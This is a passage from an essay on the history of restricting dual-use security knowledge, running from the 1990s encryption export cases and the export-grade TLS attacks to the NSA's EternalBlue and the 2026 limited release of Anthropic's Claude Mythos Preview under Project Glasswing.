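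The judges indicated that this meant intermediate scrutiny, the standard used in *O'Brien*. National security could outweigh the interest in exchanging code, they wrote, but the government had to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". They could not tell from the evidence whether the government had shown this. They required much more of the government than Richey had. If a court required such proof, it would matter whether a cipher was already available abroad, because controlling an American copy might then do little to keep the cipher from a foreign army.

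The Sixth Circuit did not strike down the licence rules, which the government had already changed. It sent the case back to Gwin's court to consider whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge under the new rules.

### How much the courts settled

The American Civil Liberties Union announced *Junger* as the first decision of its kind from a federal appeals court. McCullagh (2000) pointed out that the *Bernstein* panel had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, before the Ninth Circuit threw out its opinion. *Junger* was the first such appeals ruling to last. It binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but judges elsewhere don't have to follow it.

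The common account makes the result sound broader than it was. In a 2026 article about export controls on AI models, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, wrote that its challenges in the 1990s helped establish that code is speech. This is fair if it means that *Junger* protected source code and that Patel's earlier rulings influenced the debate. But the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* goes further, calling Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and free speech. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and the only appeals opinion that upheld it no longer counts as precedent.

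A court that followed *Junger* could agree that code is speech and still uphold a control on it if the government had good evidence of harm. The judges also did not consider whether the Constitution protects object code, the form in which people buy most software. Nor did they decide whether a licence system for source code is a prior restraint, which was the main question in Fletcher's opinion.

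### The January 2000 rule

The White House announced on 16 September 1999 that it would relax the controls, and the new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the Commerce Department's licences, let American companies sell encryption with keys of any length to foreign individuals and businesses after a single technical review. They could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. A company that had submitted a complete request for review could generally start exporting to customers outside government after 30 days, unless the bureau told it otherwise. The bureau said it would use reviews to classify products, not to delay or refuse sales.

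Public source code got easier treatment. Anyone could post it online without a review or a licence, on these terms:

- The publisher had to send the bureau the internet address, or a copy of the code, by the time of publication. An email was enough, and people who later used the code did not have to report it.
- The code could not come with an agreement to pay a fee or royalty on commercial products made from it. Copyright alone did not break this condition. Code with such an agreement also needed no review, but its exporter might have to report on foreign products made with it.
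- The publisher could not knowingly send the code directly to seven embargoed countries: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Posting it where anyone could download it did not count as doing so.

This solved the practical problem Bernstein and Junger had faced, because researchers now had to notify officials but did not need their permission to publish code. They also did not have to check who was downloading it, so the State Department's 1994 advice on keeping foreigners out of download sites was obsolete.

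The government gave up less in principle. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) told Bernstein's lawyer in February that it believed its rules had always been constitutional. It still treated printed and electronic code differently because electronic code was easier to run, but said this now had "little or no practical effect" on Bernstein. His lawyers objected that researchers still had to notify the government about electronic code but not about the same code on paper. This was a real difference, but notification was a far smaller burden than applying for a licence that officials could refuse, with no deadline for deciding.

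In October the Bureau of Export Administration loosened the rules further for sales to the European Union and eight other countries, so companies no longer had to wait 30 days or treat government customers there differently.

### What ended the controls

McCullagh wrote in 2003 that people had credited the three lawsuits with forcing the government to retreat. The timing partly supports this. Officials announced the new policy four months after the *Bernstein* panel ruled against the government, and issued it before a larger group of judges could decide the case. The exception for public source code closely matched what the three men had asked for.

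But the lawsuits do not explain the rest of the rule. The panel's First Amendment ruling covered only source code that researchers used to express ideas. The judges left in place Patel's broader declaration, which extended to other encryption software and to devices, because they would not rewrite the rules to separate the parts. But the declaration protected only Bernstein's own publishing, which did not help American companies that wanted to sell finished products. No court had ordered officials to let a company export browsers with 128-bit keys. The government could also still have won. Two weeks after the announcement, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein*, and by then the government had won in the trial courts against both Karn and Junger.

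Industry had more reason to care about finished products, and the rule shows signs of industry's influence. Officials showed drafts to selected industry groups and wrote reporting requirements to suit companies' normal business methods. The 1999 survey had just shown how many rival products were available abroad, which strengthened the companies' case. The bureau acknowledged companies' concern that the European Union might let its own firms export encryption freely, and promised to act if that put American exporters at a disadvantage. An international agreement among exporting countries had also removed its limits on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits.

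Congress put pressure on the administration to relax the controls. In 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, which would have freed most encryption exports, but Congress never passed it. By changing the rules itself, the administration kept control of details such as the reviews and the embargoes, which it might have lost if Congress had written the policy.

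The public record does not show how officials weighed these pressures. Commercial pressure, backed by foreign competition and the threat of legislation, most likely ended the limits on products, and the lawsuits probably helped to win the exception for source code. The bureau said that the exception was also partly meant to accommodate open-source development, in which programmers publish their code for others to use and improve. Machines that could break 56-bit keys in less than a day had also made the old limits hard to defend.

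### Later cases about functional code

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hackers' magazine, for posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer code, including object code, could be speech. But it upheld an order that stopped Corley from posting the program or linking to it, because Congress had banned such tools for what they did rather than for any ideas they expressed. Bernstein's side had feared this reasoning because it could also support a ban on publishing a program that breaks a cipher.

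In May 2013 the State Department applied the arms rules again. It told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer while officials decided whether the files needed a licence. The group obeyed, but people had already copied the files and posted them elsewhere. It sued in 2015, and the next year a federal appeals court in New Orleans refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the restriction during the lawsuit. The majority thought that publication could cause permanent harm to national security, while the group's loss would be temporary if it won. The majority did not decide whether the restriction violated the First Amendment.

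In 2018 the government settled the case and agreed to let the group publish. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the agreement. Rules issued in 2020 moved these files to the Commerce Department's control and required a licence to post them online in a form ready for a 3D printer. Twenty years earlier, the government had required people only to send an email before posting encryption source code.

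## 2000 to 2017: what weak keys and secret flaws cost defenders

The government dropped its limits on key length in January 2000, but the short keys stayed in web software for more than fifteen years. Netscape had designed SSL, the protocol that protects traffic between browsers and websites, while the limits were in force. American servers had to offer strong encryption to Americans and weak encryption to foreigners, so SSL let the browser and server use the strongest encryption that both supported. It included an export mode with 512-bit RSA keys. These were weak despite being much longer than the 56-bit keys of DES, because an attacker can break RSA by factoring, which is much faster than trying every key.

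TLS, the successor to SSL, still included export mode when the internet's standards body approved it in 1999, as Adrian (2016) pointed out in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*. The computer scientist Ed Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015) that export mode outlived the export rules because some software still depended on it.

### Three attacks on export-grade encryption

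On 3 March 2015, a team that included Karthikeyan Bhargavan of INRIA, a French computer science institute, announced a weakness called FREAK. Someone who could intercept a connection could push the browser and the website into export mode, which neither had chosen. This worked only if the website still accepted export mode and the browser had one of several programming bugs. The attacker then had to break the short key. Matthew Green reported in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) that a colleague had broken such keys in about 7.5 hours each, using $104 of rented computing.

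Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet every day to find which secure web servers at public addresses would accept export keys. Of the about 14 million servers whose certificates browsers trusted, 36.7 percent accepted them on the day of the announcement. Green wrote that most of these appeared to belong to content delivery networks, companies that serve web pages for many other sites. Because a few companies could fix so many servers, the share had fallen to 6.5 percent by about 10 March.

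In May, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. This time the flaw was in TLS itself, so all modern browsers were vulnerable. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 92 percent of the exposed popular sites used one of two 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

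A third attack, DROWN, followed in March 2016. It put modern connections at risk if a server still accepted the 1995 version of SSL, even if no visitor used it. The last column of the table comes from InfoconDB's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, the summary of a talk Adrian gave later that year.

| Attack | What the export rules had weakened | Exposed servers with trusted certificates, at announcement | Exposed sites among the million most popular, at announcement | Servers with trusted certificates still exposed later in 2016 |
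|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | RSA keys | 36.7% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Logjam | Diffie-Hellman key exchange | 3.4% | 8.4% | 1% |
| DROWN | Keys of ordinary ciphers | 22% | 25% | 16% |

The rule targeted foreigners, but the exposed sites included those of the White House, the Internal Revenue Service and the NSA itself. Felten wrote that the agency's policy had "boomeranged". The government could not confine the weakness to foreigners because the same servers handled everyone's connections, and an attacker could tamper with the choice between strong and weak keys. Officials had meant only the NSA to be able to break the 512-bit keys, Adrian and colleagues wrote, but two decades of better algorithms and faster computers let many others break them without having to steal anything.

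The scans measured exposure to the three attacks but could not show whether anyone had used them to steal data. The discoverers of DROWN had no reason to believe that anyone had used it before they announced it. The export rules were only partly to blame, since programmers also wrote faulty browsers and operators left an obsolete option switched on. Besides withholding strong encryption, the rules led companies to build a weaker version, which caused the later trouble. A developer who simply declines to release a product leaves no such weaker version behind.

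The Logjam researchers also suspected that the NSA was using a break of its own. They estimated that for about $13 million an agency could build hardware that would complete the groundwork for attacking one 1,024-bit prime within a year. Breaking a single such prime would expose about 66 percent of virtual private networks, the encrypted links that companies use to connect offices and remote staff. Leaked NSA documents about decrypting these links fitted this explanation, though the researchers accepted that the agency might have had another method. If they were right, the NSA was collecting intelligence through a weakness that also exposed American companies to any other government with enough money.

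### Hacking tools stolen from the NSA

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools, taken from the NSA, for hacking network equipment. eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?* reported that Cisco had to repair one flaw but had already fixed another in 2011, and that Fortinet found the tools affected only its software from before 2012. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher in Berkeley, argued that the theft changed the case for secrecy. Officials had until then mostly asked how likely someone else was to discover the same flaw, but now they also had to ask how likely someone was to steal it from them.

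The most damaging tool was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Bruce Schneier, a critic of the NSA's secrecy, described the tool's history in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* (Schneier on Security). The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years, and its staff had worried about what would happen if it got out. When the agency realised that the Shadow Brokers had the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

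On 12 May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. The US government later blamed North Korea. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported in *Investigation* (2017) that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

The auditors found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service. It locked devices at 34 of them, and the other 46 had problems such as having to shut down their email as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Officials counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,494, and five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No health service body paid the ransom. A security researcher prevented further damage by finding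 and activating a "kill switch" that evening.

### Who was to blame for WannaCry

In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws and compared the theft to somebody stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted governments to report every flaw to the company that could fix it. He also accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility, and said customers could not protect themselves without updating their systems.

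The audit supports his point about updates. Every infected health service organisation ran unsupported or unpatched versions of Windows, and most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The health service's technology body had sent urgent alerts in March and April. Before the attack, it had inspected security at 88 trusts, and all had failed.

Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, argued that disclosing software flaws does not reliably protect users. In remarks that FedScoop reported, he said that many people do not install patches and that large companies often hold back because an update can break their custom software. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so disclosure may help them attack anyone who is slow to update. In *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (2017), Ledgett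 called it dangerous to release every flaw.

Ledgett was right that disclosure would not have protected every machine. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, hospitals would have had years instead of two months to install the patch, and Windows XP would have received it before Microsoft ended regular support in 2014. The NSA's warning did help, because Microsoft released the patch about a month before the tool became public. The agency was responding to the theft, though, and might otherwise have kept the flaw secret for much longer.

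### How the government decides which flaws to disclose

Since 2010 the government has had a procedure for these decisions, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" here means competing interests. Agencies weigh whether to tell the maker of the software, so that it can repair the flaw, or to keep the flaw for spying and police work. In 2014 Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the questions they ask:

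- How widely do important systems use the software?
- How much risk does the flaw pose if nobody repairs it?
- How badly does the government need the intelligence it could collect?
- How likely is it that someone else will find the flaw?

Schneier and two colleagues at Harvard studied more than 4,300 flaws and concluded that other people rediscover 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, studied a much smaller set and estimated less than 6 percent a year. If these rates stayed constant, the chance of rediscovery over five years would be 56 to 67 percent on the Harvard figures, but below 27 percent on RAND's. NSA insiders replied that the agency uses whole classes of flaws that outside researchers do not know about. Schneier answered that the tools the Shadow Brokers published were not consistently different from what researchers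 find.

He proposed that the government keep a flaw secret for no more than six months, with one six-month extension possible in exceptional cases. Under that limit, the NSA would have had to report the Windows flaw years before the theft. The agency would have lost a valuable source of intelligence, the quality of which a former employee called "unreal".

In Nextgov's *Stop Blaming NSA for the Ransomware Attack* (2017), Daniel said that telling a company about a flaw can deprive the government of intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack, prevent the theft of trade secrets or reveal even more dangerous flaws. His successor, Rob Joyce, called a policy of disclosing everything "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" in a statement that Sauter (2017) reproduced in *Document*. Joyce added that the United States cannot see which flaws its adversaries use, so the flaws it discloses are unlikely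 to be the ones they are using.

This last argument weakens the case for disclosure as a defence against foreign spies, but it does not apply to stolen flaws, which adversaries certainly have. The benefits of secrecy are also harder to judge than the harms, because outsiders can count cancelled hospital appointments but not the attacks that secret intelligence prevented. In 1980, Inman had asked the public to accept a similar imbalance.

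Joyce issued his statement in November 2017 with a public charter for the VEP. The charter named the agencies on its review board, including the State and Commerce departments and agencies with protective missions, and required the board to regularly reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret. This was an improvement by the legitimacy test, but software makers and users still could not challenge decisions they did not know about.

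Joyce also promised annual reports with figures. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* described the first public numbers, which Senator Ron Wyden released as the Biden administration was ending. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* counted 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023. Ten of these were flaws that the board had reconsidered from earlier years, so the government does sometimes reverse its decisions. But officials did not know how many of the 39 the makers had fixed.

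The public appendix also left out how many flaws the government kept. An NSA director had said that the agency disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it found, but nobody outside government can check this without that number. Even an accurate percentage would be a poor measure of risk, because the Windows flaw alone did more damage than hundreds of minor ones could have. Some flaws also bypass the process through exceptions that only the congressional intelligence committees can examine.

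### Export controls on "intrusion software"

While the NSA was keeping its own tools secret, governments were trying to restrict private trade in similar ones. In December 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added controls related to "intrusion software", which they defined roughly as software that evades a computer's protections to extract data or run somebody else's instructions. Britain and France wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

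The control on knowledge was the main problem for defenders. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to show how an attacker could use it before a company will take it seriously, and that explanation can also help someone build intrusion software. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, published a draft rule that would have required a licence to send controlled items or knowledge to any country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for tools that used undisclosed flaws.

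Security researchers and technology companies objected in more than 200 public comments. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, because its engineers in different countries discuss flaws every day. Published information was exempt, so a researcher could have described a flaw publicly without a licence but might have needed one to report it privately to a foreign company. The arms rules had created the same problem for mathematicians in 1980. This version was worse for defenders, because private reporting gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it.

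The bureau withdrew the draft for revision, and in 2016 the United States went back to the other Wassenaar countries to renegotiate. In December 2017 the member countries agreed that the control on technical knowledge would no longer cover sharing information about a flaw with those responsible for repairing it, or exchanging information needed to respond to an attack.

The United States never enforced the 2015 draft, so most of the evidence against it is prediction. Other countries had already adopted the controls, however, and in 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a Tokyo contest that paid researchers for finding flaws, because it was unsure what Japan's version of the rules allowed.

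The process worked better than the one that produced the 40-bit limit in 1992, because officials first heard from defenders, who knew something the drafters had missed. The exemptions left the controls on commercial spying tools in place. The Commerce Department finally issued an American version of the controls in October 2021, with a licence exception for most ordinary security work.

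## 2019 to May 2026: AI developers decide for themselves

When AI companies began training models with dangerous abilities, they faced much the same choice as the NSA had with its Windows flaw. They knew about the ability before anyone else and had to decide whether to share it. Unlike the NSA, they hoped to sell what they were holding back, and no American law required them to get permission before releasing it.

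### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It could write several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI (2019) warned that people might use it to generate misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. The company published a technical paper and a version with about a twelfth as many parameters, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

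In May, OpenAI adopted a staged release, in which a developer first gives a model to a few chosen users, or releases a weaker version, and widens access later. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four academic partners studied the larger versions under a legal agreement.

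The partners found that GPT-2 could be misused. Cornell researchers reported that 72 percent of one group of readers found its articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. But the last increase in the model's size made its text only slightly more credible. Readers gave text from the 355-million, 774-million and full versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI, which had seen no strong evidence of misuse, cited the small final gain as a reason to release the full model.

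Outsiders had reproduced the model by then. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Later that month two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, published their own version of the full model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. The students argued that publishing would help defenders because large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by other models. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also reproduced GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers.

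Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, accepted that secrecy was no longer "a valid release strategy" because motivated people could copy the results. They still valued the nine-month staged release because it gave OpenAI time to study the risks and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read.

Critics had doubted OpenAI's motive from the start. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered the withholding a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. The lack of visible misuse suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the immediate danger. Withholding the full model cannot explain the lack of misuse, because from August anyone could use a version half its size. But OpenAI had looked for misuse on public forums, where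 it was unlikely to see what a government was doing.

OpenAI could at least control the pace of release. In 2022 Stability AI tried to start with a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but somebody leaked the model's weights (its trained parameters) 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Written rules for release

Leading developers then began to write down in advance what would make them hold a model back. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In each, the company names dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, tests new models against them and promises stronger safeguards before it releases a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI's first version covered four kinds of risk, including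 cybersecurity, and allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place.

These frameworks did better on the legitimacy test than what came before, because outsiders could compare a company's decision with reasons it had given beforehand. But the company chose the thresholds, judged the results and could rewrite the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

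The US government could examine models but could not block their release. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI did the same in May 2026, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the announcement, the company relied on what its staff had seen the model do in the preceding weeks and cited no threshold from its scaling policy.

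Finding a flaw is different from writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and it built working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). Mozilla had already fixed these flaws, and the test left out some of Firefox's protective layers, so the exploits would not have worked on an ordinary user's computer. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this skill was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

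Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The whole search of OpenBSD took a thousand attempts and cost less than $20,000.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. The capability is therefore dual-use, and a developer cannot simply leave out the dangerous part.

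Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

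In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was not true that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had said that its public models could already find serious flaws almost everywhere its researchers looked. But AISI's tests also covered carrying out attacks, where Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of every earlier model when Anthropic announced it.

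### Who got access

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 11 outside launch partners were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them in its announcement. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use during the trial, after which participants would pay. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

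The selection favoured companies whose software many others depend on, so one repair could protect millions of people. This was a sensible use of a scarce resource, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged on 2 June that the first group had few members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the larger programme reached only a tiny share of them.

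The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, warned in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that people who maintain open-source software or the systems that run physical infrastructure, in particular, might lack money, staff or access to models like Mythos. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme, and the company scanned many of their projects itself.

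Defenders outside the programme could still use Anthropic's public models. In the three weeks after the company launched a security tool based on one of them, customers used the tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws. In October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three levels of access that security teams could apply for.

Officials got information about Mythos Preview before they got access to it. Anthropic said it was discussing the model's abilities with the US government. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and were still working to get federal agencies access. OpenAI had chosen to release its security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers. In Britain, AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one.

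### What the programme fixed

In its second *Project Glasswing* post, on 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The model also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Progress on open-source software was much slower. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects and, by the model's estimate, had found 6,202 serious flaws. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of them and found that about 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design repairs quickly enough.

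About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity counted 26,153 findings, of which about a tenth had reached maintainers and 202 were listed as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Of the flaws that maintainers also rated, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as serious, but the maintainers agreed that only 51.3 percent were. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figures came from Anthropic's records.

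This left Anthropic with thousands of unreported flaws in other people's software. Many may be false alarms or minor, and the company meant to report the real ones, whereas the NSA had kept its Windows flaw to use it. But a thief could use the list whatever the reason for compiling it. The delay also let others find some of the flaws first, and Garrity found 18 that somebody had repaired before Anthropic reported them.

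The programme passes the defender test for the companies inside it. Volunteer maintainers benefited less, because they were short of time for repairs and the model mostly gave them more flaws to fix. Aspen Digital similarly concluded that the new models in general had sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

### How long the lead lasted

Rival companies caught up in weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version of Mythos Preview then managed 6 of 10. TechInformed reported after a test in July that four publicly available models had finished the attack, and that the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. These were closed models, which their developers run on their own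 computers and can monitor, so a criminal would still have had to get past the safeguards.

Open-weight models matter more for the leakage test because users can remove their safeguards and run them in private. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far they lag behind closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 security tasks and also ran the leading ones through the simulated attack. It then found the closed model with a comparable score and counted the months between the two release dates. The gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

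Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, made a separate estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of models' security abilities. On 8 December, AISI repeated its comparison using harder simulated attacks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The table compares the results.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a comparable score | Lag |
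|---|---|---|---|
| 70 separate tasks, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| 32-step simulated attack, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's security index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Three new simulated attacks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

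AISI regarded the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the separate tasks, because there were only a few. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it had not tuned its methods to get the best out of them. The lag could have grown after a sudden jump like Mythos Preview. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, was significantly behind the latest frontier models. But its successor matched Mythos 5 by the end of the year. If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, which seems likely, Anthropic's decision kept such abilities out of freely downloadable models for about seven months. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

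Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that this speed made the debate pointless. He agreed with the security agencies of five allied governments that nobody could restrict such capabilities to well-meaning users any longer. He was right that no developer could withhold them for long, but a few months' delay helps if defenders use it to make repairs, as Mozilla did.

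The usefulness of withholding a capability depends on what happens afterwards. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, because they can remove flaws before their software ships, and so expect the dangerous period to be temporary. Schneier thinks it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will win. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, he wrote that longer keys favour the defender in encryption, but that software defenders have no such advantage and the balance between attack and defence can change overnight.

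By late October, a wave of serious flaw disclosures had become known as "Black October". Lambert (2026) described it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when AI's security risks began to materialise, but he also took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

### The case for and against the developer's choice

The best argument for letting Anthropic decide is that it knew about the danger first. In March its researchers found that Opus 4.6 almost never built an exploit without help, and a month later they described a model that did so routinely. No official could have written a rule for that ability in time. Anthropic could also act within weeks, and it needed no legal power to decline to sell its own product, whereas the Patent Office needed a statute to silence Davida in 1978 because he wanted to publish. Anthropic said in May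 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and a manufacturer that believes this has a responsibility to hold back.

Writers at DeepLearning.AI supported private control for a different reason. They wanted the market, not the government, to develop standard tests, because they thought compulsory testing would slow American companies and might help large ones shut out open-source rivals. They also pointed out that officials might order changes to a model without disclosing their reasons.

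Schneier objected that a company gains from such a decision and asks the public to trust it. The restriction brought Anthropic enormous publicity and gave its model to some of the world's largest technology companies, which would later pay to use it. Anthropic also lost sales to everyone else, so outsiders cannot easily determine its motive. It did offer more evidence than a secretive agency would have. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it published a 244-page account of a model that it was not selling. It also published digital fingerprints of some of its secret findings so that it could later prove it had held them in April, but until it releases the findings, the fingerprints cannot show that they are real.

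The objection about mandate applies less to the withholding than to Anthropic's choice of who got access. A bank inside Glasswing could use the model to stop a fraud while its competitor could not, and Anthropic offered no appeal to an outside body. Stanford researchers foresaw this problem in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. They also feared that testers who depended on a developer for access might hesitate to share unflattering results. Anthropic accepted part of this argument, suggesting that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. But no such body existed in April, and waiting for one would have left defenders without the model.

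By early May the Trump White House had told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give the model to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. Anthropic did not say whether it would dispute the government's authority to limit a private preview. On 2 June, after several weeks of working with the government and others, it announced the larger expansion. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered it to withdraw its two most advanced models.

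## June to September 2026: the government orders and requests limits

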